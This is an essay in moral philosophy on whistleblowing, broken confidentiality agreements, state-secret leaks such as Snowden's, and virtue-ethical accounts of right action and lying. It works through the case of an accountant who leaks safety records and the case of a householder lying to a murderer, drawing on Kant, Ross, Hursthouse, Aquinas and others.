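Some promises do not bind at all. Boot (2018), in *No Right to Classified Public Whistleblowing*, says that someone who swore to kill an innocent child does not have to do it. If the accountant's promise were like that, she could talk freely and would owe the firm no apology.

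But she promised to keep records confidential, not to hide wrongdoing, and most of the records contain only ordinary information such as salaries and client lists. Boot argues similarly that officials who swear to keep state secrets in a reasonably just state are bound by that promise, because keeping it does not normally require wrongdoing, although weightier reasons can override it.

The promise might also be valid but not cover these records. A babysitter who promises not to disturb the parents at the theatre does not break her promise if she phones them because the house is on fire. The accountant could say that nobody signing an ordinary confidentiality agreement understands it to cover hidden dangers. Few firms would add a clause explicitly covering evidence that their products may kill people, and few accountants would sign it. This is harder to say about state secrets, because a state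 asks its officials to keep secrets whose importance they often cannot judge, and an official's promise would commit her to little if she could decide for herself which secrets it covered.

If the promise is void or does not cover the records, the firm cannot complain that she broke it. If it binds her but other reasons outweigh it, she should break it as little as she can, for instance by first raising the matter with someone inside the firm and leaving out pages about other matters. If it binds her absolutely, she may not publish the records, however many people are in danger.

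Boot uses Kant's argument against false promises to show that breaking a promise is a pro tanto wrong. But that argument is about people who make promises they don't intend to keep, so it does not show that the accountant, who signed in good faith, may never break her promise.

### Conflicting duties in Kant and Ross

In *The Right and the Good*, the British philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) holds that promises bind us but can be outweighed. He imagines that he has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and could prevent a serious accident by not turning up. He should obviously prevent the accident. Ross rejects the consequentialist explanation that he should do so because it does more good. If he could do exactly as much good by helping a stranger as by keeping his promise, he would have no doubt that he ought to keep it. So the promise has some weight apart from its results.

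Ross calls keeping a promise a *prima facie* duty, which means it would be a person's actual duty if nothing else of moral importance were involved. He lists others, including making up for past wrongs, helping people and not injuring them, and considers the duty not to injure people stricter than the duty to help them. When these duties conflict, a person has to study the situation until they form an opinion about which matters most, and Ross admits that this is never more than an opinion.

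Ross contrasts this with Kant, who, he says, allows no exception to perfect duties for the sake of imperfect ones. Kant's own account is less simple. In the introduction to the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he says that duties cannot conflict, because a duty is something a person must do, and two incompatible acts cannot both be necessary. But grounds of obligation, the considerations that tend to make an act a duty, can conflict. The stronger ground then prevails, and the weaker one does not amount to a duty in that situation.

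This is quite close to the view of Ross, who apologised for the term "prima facie duty" because a prima facie duty is not strictly a duty. Both could say that the accountant's promise and the danger to customers each bear on what she must do, but that only one of them settles it.

Ross relies on judgment to tell which is stronger, while Kant gives a partial ranking. In his 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace*, Kant calls respect for people's rights an absolute duty and benevolence a conditional one. He says that anyone who wants to enjoy feeling benevolent should first make sure that she has not violated anyone's rights.

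This ranking favours the firm only if it has a right to her silence and the customers have no right to a warning. If the customers have a right not to be exposed to dangers the seller is hiding, both sides have rights and the ranking does not settle whose right comes first. It also matters to Ross whether the accountant would be helping the customers or avoiding injuring them. He lets helping override a promise only when it does a great deal of good and the promise is comparatively trivial, and her contract with the firm is hardly trivial. But if her figures help keep a dangerous product on sale, the stricter duty not to injure people also counts in favour of speaking.

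Other writers think that such conflicts are real and that either choice involves doing wrong. CFA Institute's *The Responsibility to Lie and the Obligation to Report* (2013), a summary of an article on whistleblowing, discusses Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed the tobacco industry's cover-up of research on the harms of smoking. Wigand had signed a confidentiality agreement with his former employer, Brown & Williamson. According to the article, a whistleblower chooses between two binding obligations and acts unethically by the standards of the one he rejects. Kant would have to deny this. Ross can explain why it seems plausible, because a promise still counts against an act that breaks it, even when something else outweighs the promise. Wigand could reasonably regret breaking his word, but if silence would have been worse, it is confusing to call his disclosure unethical.

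### Kant against exposing people

Kant does not discuss whistleblowing, but several of his remarks seem to count against it. In *The Metaphysic of Ethics*, an old English translation that includes the *Doctrine of Virtue*, he condemns spreading reports that damage someone's honour, even if they are true. He thinks such reports weaken respect for humanity in general and dull our moral feelings by getting us used to other people's vices. He says we should keep quiet about their faults and cast "a veil of charity" over them. He also calls prying into other people's morals an insult that anyone may resist, and says that a friend must not pass on a secret without permission, even to someone trustworthy.

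In context, these remarks do much less to condemn the accountant. Kant defines the vice as a taste for spreading such reports "apart from any particular purpose", and describes people who enjoy exposing others because it makes them feel no worse than anyone else. The accountant's purpose is to warn people. The translation also exempts statements made before a court, although Kant's German is less clear on this point. His remarks do give her a reason to be selective, so if the files also show that a manager is being treated for drinking that has nothing to do with the safety failures, she should leave it out.

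The passage on friendship is about someone who needs to confide his opinions on government or religion, or his own faults, and fears that others would use them against him. Keeping such a secret usually endangers nobody. The firm did not show the accountant its records out of any such need to confide. Kant's remarks on prying apply more naturally to the reporter, who went looking for other people's misconduct and may film much of their private conversation while waiting for it.

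### Kant in favour of publicity

Kant also defended open criticism of institutions by the people who work in them. In his 1784 essay *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?*, he distinguishes two uses of reason. A person uses reason privately when he is doing his job, and publicly when he writes as a scholar for the whole reading public. An officer must obey orders on duty, but he may publish his views on the errors of the military service. A clergyman must teach his church's doctrines to his congregation, but he is free, and even obliged, to publish his objections to them. He would have to resign if he thought the doctrines contradicted the essence of religion.

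By this reasoning, the accountant could do her job and also publish an article on how accounting rules let firms hide dangers. It is less clear that she could publish the firm's files, because the officer in Kant's example publishes his opinion of the army but does not reveal its plans.

A later passage in the essay helps her more. Kant imagines a group of clergymen who swear to keep a fixed set of doctrines forever, to control what the people believe. He says this contract would be void even if the highest authorities ratified it, because it would prevent later generations from correcting their knowledge. So Kant thought a contract could be void because of what it did to people who had never agreed to it. A confidentiality agreement does not forbid customers to find out the truth for themselves, but they may have no way to do so if all the evidence is in the firm's files.

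*Perpetual Peace* contains a more general test, which scholars call the publicity principle. An action that affects other people's rights is unjust if its maxim cannot be made public. For Kant, a maxim fails this test if announcing it would defeat the agent's purpose or turn everyone against that purpose. In one of his examples, a ruler promises to help another state, finds that keeping the promise would be ruinous, and says that he made it as sovereign but must now act merely as an official who answers to his own state. If he announced this policy in advance, no other state would rely on him.

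The firm fails this test badly, since it could not tell customers that it hides dangers to keep them buying. Copying the records in secret does not by itself make the accountant fail, because the test applies to her maxim rather than to each thing she does. A tax office can announce that it makes surprise inspections without saying when the next one will be. In the same way, she could tell an employer that she will keep every secret except evidence of a hidden danger, and an honest employer could still hire her. But her maxim might defeat its own purpose if she announced it, because a dishonest employer would not hire her and she would never see the evidence. Even so, it threatens only those who are hiding a danger.

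Kant used the principle to condemn even rebellion against a tyrant, because people founding a state could not announce that they meant to rebel from time to time. Likewise, an official about to swear an oath of secrecy could hardly announce that she would break it whenever she saw fit. But Kant admitted that satisfying the principle does not prove that a maxim is just, since a sufficiently powerful person has no need to hide his plans.

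Kant adds a positive principle that any maxim that *needs* publicity to achieve its aim agrees with both right and politics. The accountant needs to publicize the records, not her maxim, so the principle does not fit her case, although it sounds like a description of whistleblowing because a warning is useless if nobody hears it. Someone who publishes a rival's medical history also needs readers, and Kant surely did not mean to approve of that. His remarks on publicity make a better case against the firm's secrecy than for the accountant's way of ending it.

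### When an employee may go public, and when she must

Philosophers of business have tried to give more definite guidance. The best-known rules come from Richard De George, who was thinking mainly of engineers and unsafe products. The University of Arkansas' *DeGeorge's Conditions* quotes his view that employees may go public if three conditions hold:

1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
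2. They have told their superiors about their concerns.
3. If their immediate superiors do nothing, they have tried every channel in the company, including the board of directors.

De George holds that they are obligated to go public only if they also have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer and good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary changes.

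These rules give the firm a chance to put things right and protect it from employees who have misunderstood what they saw. But an employee who takes her evidence to the board may be showing it to the people who hid the danger, who may then destroy it. TU Delft teaches a more flexible version, in which she only has to use as many internal procedures as are reasonable given the danger to others and to herself.

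Davis, in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argues that this standard theory does not fit the facts about whistleblowers. According to the theory, whistleblowers can prevent serious harm without sacrificing too much, but they often ruin their careers. Some reveal wrongs, such as deception, that injure nobody physically. They also often fail to prevent any harm. Davis discusses Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* and who gave evidence to the official inquiry after the shuttle had broken apart and seven people had died.

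Davis concludes that the obligation to speak out comes from complicity. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* quotes his observation that whistleblowers are "generally deeply involved in the activity they reveal". On his theory, a person must speak out when she has good reason to believe that her organisation is doing something seriously wrong and that her own work will contribute to it if she stays silent. This obligation holds even if she does not expect speaking out to prevent any harm.

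Critics reply that Davis has misread both the standard theory and some of the cases. For example, De George requires only that a whistleblower have good reason to expect success, not that he succeed. Davis's theory also does not easily explain the duties of people who are not involved in the wrongdoing. Suppose a cleaner finds the accountant's records in a wastepaper basket, and they show that a lift is about to fall. He plainly ought to tell someone, but not because of complicity, since he has done nothing to help the firm hide the danger. The duty to speak out seems to come from the ability to prevent serious harm as well as from complicity.

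De George and Davis both start with an individual who has to decide whether to blow the whistle. In *Theories of whistleblowing*, Ceva and Bocchiola (2019) contrast this kind of approach, which treats disclosure as a last resort for an individual acting on conscience, with one that treats it as an ordinary duty of people who work in an organisation. In their earlier book, *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* (2018), they argue that whistleblowing as an act of individual dissent may be praiseworthy but is not a duty, though it can become one when it is part of how an organisation holds its members to account.

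In *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within*, Bocchiola and Ceva treat whistleblowing as part of an "ethics of office", which holds that the people in an institution's positions are primarily responsible for overseeing what it does and correcting its faults. On this view, an accountant who reports a false entry is doing her job, just as she is when she checks the totals.

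This removes much of the apparent conflict between doing one's job and reporting wrongdoing, and it gives organisations a reason to provide safe ways to report. It helps less when the leaders are the wrongdoers, because the institution may then be unable to correct itself. Ceva and Bocchiola think the two approaches can work together, so someone who has done her duty by reporting internally might still go to the press as a last resort.

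### Leaking state secrets

Boot gives three reasons why leaking classified documents is a pro tanto wrong. The leaker usually breaks a promise. She also violates the duties of her role, since civil servants ordinarily serve a democratic state best by obeying superiors who answer to elected politicians. And by publishing a secret, she decides alone that the information should not be secret, a decision voters entrusted to those politicians.

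Boot draws this last reason partly from Rahul Sagar, a political theorist who has written on state secrecy. In *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, Kumar and Santoro reply that a leaker may bypass elected officials without undermining democracy, because she gives citizens the evidence they need to judge for themselves. Sagar also objects that leakers cannot foresee all the effects of what they reveal or know why officials kept it secret. Kumar and Santoro answer that everyone acts with incomplete information, and that evidence of a crime or a gross violation of rights can be reason enough to disclose it. That is fair, but a leaker should be more cautious than most people, because she usually cannot ask anyone whether a document is dangerous and cannot take it back after releasing it.

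Many lawyers defend leakers by appealing to a right to free expression, which Boot thinks is a mistake. A law against leaking would make little sense if the law also gave people a right to leak. Besides, people normally don't have to show that they are serving the public each time they exercise a right, but the courts and lawyers who defend leakers weigh the public benefit of each disclosure against its harm.

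A moral right to do wrong, which some philosophers believe in, would not help either. For instance, a rich man who gives nothing to charity may be acting badly, but nobody may force him to give. Boot argues that even if such rights exist, they do not protect very harmful acts, and a mistaken leak can be very harmful. During the Second World War, an American naval officer, Morton Seligman, leaked decoded Japanese messages to a journalist. A newspaper story then revealed that the navy had details of Japan's battle plans. The Japanese never realised that the Americans had broken their code, but they would almost certainly have changed it if they had.

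Boot therefore proposes that leaking should remain a crime, but that a leaker should be able to argue in court that she was justified, as someone who injures an attacker can plead self-defence. The leak can be justified only if it revealed grave government wrongdoing, or a far-reaching policy that the government hid to prevent debate. She should also have tried more discreet channels first, unless they were futile or dangerous or the threat was urgent, and have removed harmful or unnecessary material from what she leaked. If she meets only some of these conditions, she may deserve a lighter sentence.

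### Snowden

In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists many classified documents about its surveillance. Whether he was right may depend on whether we are judging what he revealed, how he got it or whom he gave it to, though people often ask the question as if he had done only one thing.

He revealed, among other things, that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. A federal judge found this unconstitutional, an appeals court ruled it illegal, and Congress changed the law. Boot counts the surveillance as grave wrongdoing and adds that its secrecy had prevented any public debate. Kant's publicity principle supports this judgement because, although a government can admit that it spies without naming its targets, this programme did not survive in its original form once the public knew about it.

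Snowden also disclosed American spying on foreigners and told a Hong Kong newspaper about the hacking of computers in China. This spying is harder to call a wrong that his fellow citizens needed to know about, because the NSA's openly stated purpose is to spy abroad. *The Ethics of Whistleblowing* (2016) argues that his aims were partly cosmopolitan, so justifying them requires principles of global justice. Such principles might support telling foreigners that the NSA was monitoring them on a vast scale, but not revealing the details of every operation.

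Snowden broke the law and his promise of secrecy to get the documents. Delmas (2015) thinks that seizing and disclosing government secrets is wrong on the face of it, though sometimes justified. According to some news reports, he also persuaded colleagues to give him their passwords, but Snowden denied this. If he did, he deceived people who had done him no wrong, and the public interest in the documents would justify the deception only if he had no other way to get them. He also took far more documents than he needed to prove that the NSA was collecting telephone records.

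Snowden said he had first raised his concerns with colleagues and superiors, but the NSA disputed this. He had some reason to doubt that official channels would work. A few months before the leaks, James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, told a Senate committee that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Bellaby (2017) notes that intelligence agencies had not revealed such abuses themselves. The public learned of them from leaks, or from an official investigation that took years and began only after media reports.

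Snowden gave most of the documents to journalists and asked them to decide what to publish. Boot recommends working with experienced news organisations because they know how to edit such material. But the journalists received the documents unedited, so the safety of everyone named in them depended on the journalists' care. Clapper called the leaks the "most damaging theft of intelligence information in our history". He was not a neutral judge, because he headed the agencies that Snowden had embarrassed, but outsiders can rarely confirm or refute such claims. If Snowden had given the documents to a foreign government, as some of his critics suspect and he denies, he would have no defence under any of these theories.

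De George's rules apply poorly to Snowden because they deal with dangerous products. Davis's theory fits better, since Snowden's work helped to run the system he exposed. But complicity would oblige him to reveal only the wrongs his work contributed to, not everything he could find. For Ceva and Bocchiola, reporting illegal surveillance internally would have been part of his job, while going to the press was at best a last resort. The case for him is strongest when he gives American journalists evidence about the telephone records, and weakest when he reveals details of foreign operations that broke no American law.

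### What the accountant should have done

The accountant, as described, went straight to the newspaper. The young inspector had already warned the managers about the safety failures, but she had not gone to the board or a regulator herself.

A Kantian who thinks the firm has a right to her silence, and the customers have no right to a warning, would say she may not publish. But Kant's texts do not commit a Kantian to this. If the agreement does not cover hidden dangers, or if the customers have a right to know about them, a Kantian can allow her to speak. Ross would probably allow it too if the danger is serious, and might say she must speak.

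Under De George's rules, she went public too soon, unless the managers' treatment of the inspector shows that the board would not have listened either. TU Delft's version would excuse her if the product might injure someone that week. If she had gone to the board without success, had convincing evidence and could expect publication to bring changes, De George would say she had to publish.

On Davis's theory, her duty depends on what she was working on when she found the records. If her accounts disguised the cost of the failures, she was helping to hide them and had a duty to speak out. If she came across the records while checking travel expenses, she had no such duty, though she was still permitted to speak. Ceva and Bocchiola would expect her to report the matter within the firm as part of her job. If that failed, they could praise her for going to the newspaper without saying she had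 to.

Boot's argument about state secrets applies only partly to her. She broke a promise and perhaps failed in her role, but voters did not choose her managers to decide what the public may know, so she needs less justification than Snowden did. Boot's conditions are still a sensible guide for her. They suggest that she should have gone to the regulator before the newspaper, unless this was likely to be futile or too slow. They also suggest that she should have covered the inspector's signature if the records would have been convincing without it.

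## How virtue ethics decides whether an act is right

De George and Boot advise people like the accountant to meet certain conditions before going public. Virtue ethicists start with what good people are like, and they disagree about how to use this to judge a particular act. Rosalind Hursthouse asks what a virtuous person would do, Michael Slote asks what motives the act expresses, and Christine Swanton asks whether the act achieves what a virtue aims at.

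### Three accounts of a right act

In *Virtue Theory and Abortion*, Hursthouse (1991) holds that an act is right if and only if a virtuous person would do it in the circumstances. A virtuous person has and exercises the virtues, which are the character traits human beings need to flourish, or live well. She later specified that the person must be acting in character, since even a good person may behave badly when drugged or exhausted. More than one act can be right in the same situation. For example, two good people might decide differently about taking a father off life support, and both could be right.

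*Qualified Agent and Agent-Based Virtue Ethics and the Problems of Right Action* (Kawall, 2014) sets out two standards in Slote's account. An act is right, in the sense of admirable, if and only if the person's overall motivation is good. Slote uses "overall motivation" to mean a general disposition, so a single good impulse does not make an act right in this sense. An act is morally acceptable if and only if it comes from good motives, such as care for others, or at least does not come from bad ones, such as malice or indifference to humanity.

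Swanton (2001), in *A Virtue Ethical Account of Right Action*, holds that an act is generous if and only if it hits the target of generosity, and right if and only if it is virtuous overall. She prefers to reserve "right" for the best act available, or one of the best. Acts that are merely good enough are "all right", and only acts that are vicious overall are wrong. She holds that a person without the virtue of generosity can do a generous thing, just as, in Aristotle's example, someone who cannot read may put a few words together correctly by accident or with prompting.

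Swanton thinks even a lie can hit the target of a virtue, because being good at deciding what to tell people does not always mean telling them the truth. She also denies that a virtuous feature always counts in an act's favour. In her example, Tim leaves a conference discussion he badly wants to join in order to talk to a lonely stranger. Because he is always sacrificing himself like this and has resolved to stop, the kindness of the act counts against it.

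If the householder lies out of concern for his friend, and the friend survives, all three philosophers can call the lie right. They can also call it right for the accountant to publish if she does so carefully and for the customers' sake, and the customers are safer as a result.

Hursthouse, Slote and Swanton disagree when a good person is unlucky. Suppose the householder says "no", but the friend has slipped out and the murderer meets him in the street. Hursthouse can still call the lie right, because a virtuous person in the householder's position would have known no more than he did. Slote can too, because the householder meant well. For Swanton, the lie was not right because it missed its target, which was to keep the friend safe, though the householder may not be to blame. Kant also let the outcome count against the liar, but not against a householder who tells the truth, whereas Swanton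 would judge both answers by the same test.

Swanton raises such cases as an objection to Hursthouse. Wise officials might restrict genetically modified food because nobody yet knows how dangerous it is, and so deprive people of cheap food that was in fact safe. Kawall imagines a doctor who treats a hundred villagers for a mild disease and permanently harms them because of an allergy nobody could have known about. He thinks the treatment was perhaps justified but hardly admirable. He proposes asking what fully informed virtuous observers would think. An act is permissible if at least one would deem it permissible, and obligatory if all would deem it obligatory.

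Suppose the firm had secretly repaired its products a week before the accountant published. Fully informed observers would know this and might all disapprove of her publishing. But the accountant could not consult them, so their opinion would not have helped her decide. She needed to ask what a good person would do with the evidence she had.

The philosophers divide differently over bad motives. If the accountant leaks out of spite, her act is not even acceptable on Slote's account. Keeping quiet may not be acceptable either, if her only reason is cowardice. Kawall discusses a similar example of Daniel Doviak's, in which a cruel man refrains from hurting someone only because he fears being caught. Slote could say that the man has a duty to refrain but needs better motives to act rightly. Kawall replies that refraining must at least be permissible.

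Swanton avoids this problem because many virtues have targets that a person can hit even with bad motives. She allows the target to vary with the context. A large donation to people in great need can be generous even if the donor gives it grudgingly, but a grudging present to a friend may not be. A safety warning seems more like the donation, since it benefits the customers whatever the accountant feels about her manager. Hursthouse, whose position lies between the other two, allows that someone with poor motives can act rightly in a loose sense, but reserves the full sense for people who act for the right reasons.

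### Apparent, resolvable and tragic dilemmas

The householder seems to face a conflict between honesty and kindness. Hursthouse thinks some such conflicts are only apparent, because the person has misunderstood one of the virtues, like the child who hides a painful truth out of kindness. The accountant would make a similar mistake if she thought discretion forbade her to mention the safety failures. A discreet person keeps confidences without hiding dangers, so she can warn the customers and still be discreet. If her promise covers the records, the conflict it creates is harder to attribute to a misunderstanding.

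In other cases the conflict is real, but one side clearly outweighs the other. In *Resolvable Dilemmas*, a chapter of *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), Hursthouse criticises writers on practical ethics for asking only which act is right and ignoring the moral remainder, which can include regret, an apology or compensation.

For Hursthouse, a person's thoughts and feelings about an act can affect whether it is right. *Virtue Ethics, Narrative, and Revisionary Accounts of Rightness* (Kawall, 2021) quotes her view that the right act may be to do something "after much painful thought, feeling deep regret", and to make some restitution. So if two accountants copied the same pages and only one was troubled by breaking her word, only she would have acted rightly in the full sense.

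If the householder's lie works, he owes very little. He could explain himself to the murderer once the man is in custody, but he has nothing to compensate him for. If the lie accidentally sends the murderer to the friend, the householder will grieve, and he owes the friend's family a truthful account. A householder who believes he may never lie can also grieve and try to make amends if his honesty gets his friend killed. *Fallacies and moral dilemmas* faults critics of some absolutist positions for overlooking the importance of remainder.

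The accountant may owe something to several people besides the inspector. She broke her word to the firm, so she should return any pages that have nothing to do with the danger and keep its other secrets. She need not compensate the firm for sales it loses because customers now know the truth, since it was never entitled to sales made by hiding a danger. Colleagues who knew nothing about the failures may lose their jobs, and she could at least say publicly that they were not involved. If the newspaper prints clients' private details that she could have removed, she owes those clients an apology and perhaps compensation.

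For Hursthouse, a tragic dilemma is one from which even a virtuous person cannot emerge "with her life unmarred". Van Zyl's *Can virtuous people emerge from tragic dilemmas having acted well?* discusses an example from Michael Walzer. A politician who believes that torture is always wrong orders the torture of a captured rebel, who probably knows where his side has hidden bombs in apartment buildings. If a virtuous person would have made the same decision, Hursthouse would call the decision right, but she thinks the act itself may be "too terrible to be called 'right' or 'good'". She does not call it wrong either, because the politician is not to blame for having only terrible options. Her definition of a right act includes this exception for tragic dilemmas.

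Van Zyl argues that the exception is a mistake. If the politician is virtuous, blameless and right in his decision, it is hard to say in what sense his act is too terrible to be right. Hursthouse says it is the sort of thing vicious people do, but her own test is what a virtuous person would do in exactly these circumstances. Hursthouse also says the act ruins a good life. Van Zyl replies that this makes the verdict depend on luck, because it denies the politician credit on account of things he could not control. She concludes that he can act well and still be full of sorrow.

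For van Zyl, how to respond afterwards is a further moral question. A person has to ask whether she owes anyone an apology, and whether carrying on as before would be disrespectful. Guilt is out of place if she did nothing wrong, and for her family's sake she may need the courage to overcome her grief. Kawall agrees, citing an army doctor who has to amputate a soldier's legs without anaesthetic. The memory may haunt the doctor for life, but most of us would admire what he did. Van Zyl's conclusion is easier to accept for the doctor than for the politician, because the soldier needed the operation, whereas the prisoner suffered for other people's benefit and may have known nothing.

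Lying to a murderer would not normally ruin the householder's life, so his dilemma is not tragic. It would be tragic if the murderer were holding the householder's daughter and threatened to kill her unless he gave up his friend. Swanton thinks a person can act rightly even in a tragic dilemma, because how she chooses is part of what she does. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a mother, Sophie, has to choose which of her children will live, and Swanton thinks she may have acted virtuously overall. But Swanton says philosophers cannot work out by themselves how a good mother would react, and would need research on mothers who have had to make such decisions.

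### Guidance for people who are not virtuous

Robert Louden objected that a virtuous person may be unable to explain her decisions to ordinary people. Rules such as "do what is honest" provide part of the explanation, and Kawall reports Hursthouse's further reply that you can often ask someone virtuous what to do. Kawall also points out that most adults have some virtue, and that we should expect them to find hard cases difficult.

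The accountant might reveal the secret by asking for advice. She could describe the problem without naming the firm, or consult a lawyer who has to keep it confidential. She should also choose someone who understands the subject because, as Swanton points out, a person can be just and generous and still lack practical wisdom in a field they know nothing about.

Hursthouse considers a more general complaint, that virtue ethicists can only assert their conclusions. If one calls the leak irresponsible and another says the same of staying silent, critics say, the theory gives no way to decide between them. She replies that these critics assume a good theory must give instructions any clever adolescent could follow. There are young mathematical geniuses but hardly any young moral ones, which suggests that moral knowledge takes experience.

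This explains why a beginner may find the question hard, but experienced people also disagree about leaks. They can still argue about it by pointing to facts, and someone who calls the leak irresponsible might change her mind on learning that the regulator had ignored two earlier warnings. If they agree on all such facts and still disagree about the leak, Hursthouse's theory may not tell them who is right.

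### Is the definition circular?

If right acts are what virtuous people do, and virtues are dispositions to do right acts, the definition is circular. Ramon Das pressed this objection by asking what makes benevolence a virtue, if not that it leads people to do right acts such as relieving suffering. Hursthouse replies that she defines the virtues as traits people need to flourish, and that these traits are dispositions to feel and react as well as to act. She leaves open whether we can understand flourishing without relying on ideas about right action.

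A related objection is that Hursthouse's account gives the wrong explanation. Warning the accountant's customers is surely right because they might otherwise be injured, not because a virtuous accountant would warn them. Kawall says that Hursthouse can accept this, because she does not try to reduce all moral ideas to virtue. But Johan Brännmark worries that the virtuous person may then be only a guide to what is right for other reasons. Kawall suggests that preventing suffering seems so obviously right to us only because we are somewhat benevolent ourselves. On his view, virtuous people approve of an act because of facts about suffering, and their approval makes it right.

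That suggestion works best where decent people agree, as they do about rescuing someone from drowning, but they do not all agree about what the householder should do. Kant could accept Hursthouse's definition and say that a virtuous person would tell the murderer the truth. To answer him, a virtue ethicist needs an account of what honesty requires.

### Exposing a wrong one took part in

Suppose the accountant had falsified the firm's figures for two years before she leaked the records. No virtuous accountant would be in her position, so it makes little sense to ask what one would do there. This is a serious problem for Hursthouse's account because, as Davis observed, people who reveal wrongdoing have often been deeply involved in it.

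*What About Ought?* (Van Zyl, 2011) discusses a similar objection by Robert Johnson. A habitual liar trying to reform should take steps such as keeping a record of his lies, but a virtuous person would have no lies to record. Daniel Russell replies on Hursthouse's behalf by distinguishing between guiding action, which means helping someone decide what to do, and assessing it, which means saying whether it merits approval. On his account, the liar ought to keep the record, but doing so is not "right", because "right" is a term of praise for excellent acts and keeping a record of one's lies is not excellent.

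Hursthouse makes the same distinction about a man who has promised marriage to two women and fathered a child with each. If he has good reason to marry one of them, he ought to, but he does not act well, because he breaks his promise to the other.

Van Zyl thinks that Russell explains why we might withhold praise, but not how the liar can work out what to do. Valerie Tiberius suggests that people like him should act on the reasons that would guide a virtuous person. Van Zyl replies that such reasons can mislead them. If the man with two fiancées is addicted to drugs, acting on a virtuous person's concern for promises might lead him to marry one of the women, when he should not marry anyone until he has overcome his addiction. She advises people with serious faults to concentrate on avoiding what a vicious person would do.

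Van Zyl's advice is useful for the guilty accountant. A vicious person in her position might destroy the entries in her own handwriting, or leak the records so as to put all the blame on her managers. So she should reveal her own part along with theirs. An innocent accountant could reasonably stay anonymous to avoid losing her job, but the guilty one should distrust that reason, because anonymity would also hide what she did. The advice does not settle whether she should go to a regulator or a newspaper, since a decent person might do either.

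Another question is whether such a person can deserve full credit. Kawall describes Henri, who happily commits petty crimes with a gang until its leaders order him to guard a kidnapped family they intend to kill. He helps the family escape, although the gang may kill him for it and the police may send him to prison. A virtuous person would never have been in the gang, so Hursthouse's account seems to imply that his act is not right. The same account counts it as right when a virtuous person declines an unfairly large slice of cake, and Kawall thinks it absurd to rank that above the rescue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some virtue ethicists, such as Talbot Brewer, would rather stop talking about right action. That would avoid having to say that Henri's act is not right, but people would still want to know how much credit he deserves.

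Kawall suggests looking at how far the person caused the situation and how serious the earlier wrong was. He contrasts Henri with Javier, who gets drunk while supposed to be watching children in a pool, wakes to their screams and saves one from drowning. The rescue does not make Javier a hero. If the accountant designed the scheme to hide the safety failures, she is more like Javier. If she entered false figures to hide someone's inflated expenses, and only later discovered that her managers were also hiding a danger, she is more like Henri.

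She also owes more than an innocent accountant would. If her figures helped to hide the danger, she should apologise to any customers who were hurt in those two years and give evidence even if it incriminates her.

### Judging what other people did

In *Does virtue ethics allow us to make better judgments of the actions of others?*, van Zyl argues that virtue ethics does not work equally well for deciding what to do, advising others and judging what they have done, although many philosophers expect this of a theory of right action. Judging someone is itself an act, and a person can do it badly even if her verdict is correct.

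One of her examples is David Pugh, who fought off five machete-wielding intruders with his bare hands. Suppose a friend of his says this was not true courage by Aristotle's standards, because Pugh was trained in martial arts and acted on instinct. The friend may be right, but he is being harsh, and he would probably have done no better himself. Finding out enough to judge accurately can also be intrusive. If a woman tells a friend that she had an abortion because she could not cope with another baby, the friend should not question her about whether her reasons were selfish.

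Hursthouse thinks that a person's motives can change our verdict on what they did. She describes admiring a colleague for speaking plainly at a meeting, until she learned that he was usually evasive and had spoken only out of spite. She then decided that he had not been honest and should have kept quiet. Van Zyl points out that we seldom know such things about other people, and may treat them unfairly if we guess. Hursthouse's verdict would also be a poor model for judging a spiteful accountant, whose silence would leave the customers in danger.

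For van Zyl, the aim is to judge virtuously. A good judge is fair and respects people's privacy. She tends to assume that someone who acts well has decent motives, but she condemns plainly vicious behaviour. Someone who reads about the accountant in the newspaper can therefore ask whether the public needed the records without speculating about her grudges. The editor deciding whether to print them has to ask more questions, because publishing her accusations without checking whether she had a reason to invent them would be unfair to the managers.

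## What honesty asks of a good person

Writers on the virtues have long disagreed about whether an honest person would lie to the murderer. Some were as strict as Kant, who forbids the householder's lie, though virtue ethicists are often said to allow it.

### Aristotle and Aquinas

In *Of truthfulness*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle writes that falsehood "in itself is vile and blamable". The chapter is about how people present themselves, so this need not be a ban on all lies. A truthful man admits the plain facts about himself, a boaster claims more than he has, and a self-deprecating man claims less. Aristotle leaves matters of justice, which surely include a murderer's question, to another virtue.

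Aristotle says that someone who tells the truth when nothing depends on it will be even more likely to tell it when something serious is at stake. That seems right about a merchant who could gain by cheating, but it is less obvious when a friend's life is at stake. Aristotle also blames a man who boasts for money more than one who boasts for honour. So he thinks a falsehood's purpose affects how bad it is, though he doesn't say that a purpose can make it right.

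The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas cites this chapter for a much firmer conclusion, that every lie is a sin. In *Lying*, part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he argues that words are by nature signs of what we think, so saying what we do not think misuses them. He holds that a good purpose cannot make an act good if it is bad in kind, because a single defect is enough to make an act bad.

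Aquinas considers the objection that we should choose the lesser evil, as a physician amputates a limb to save the body, and that giving a would-be killer a false belief does less harm than letting him kill. He replies that harm is not the only thing that makes a lie wrong. Just as we may not steal to give to the poor, we may not lie to rescue someone, whatever the danger. We may, however, hide the truth prudently, for example by leaving things unsaid. This does not extend to giving false signals, since he counts a misleading nod as a lie, and in *Of Dissimulation And Hypocrisy* he condemns pretending by one's actions to be what one is not.

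Aquinas's comparison with theft raises a difficulty, because he allows that in extreme need all things may be common property, so taking them is not stealing. If need can change what counts as theft, perhaps it can also change what counts as a lie. Aquinas could answer that property is a human arrangement, whereas words naturally express thoughts. But people also decide by convention when words count as expressing thoughts, which is why an actor who says he is the king of Denmark does not lie.

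Aquinas agrees with Kant that one may never lie, but he judges lying far less harshly. Kant called it the greatest violation of a person's duty to himself as a moral being. Aquinas ranks lies partly by their purpose, and counts a harmless lie that saves a life among the minor sins he calls venial. In the Book of Exodus, Hebrew midwives lie to Pharaoh to avoid killing newborn boys, and God rewards them. Aquinas says God rewarded them for their kindness and their fear of God, not for the lie. He could likewise admire the householder's motive without approving of his lie.

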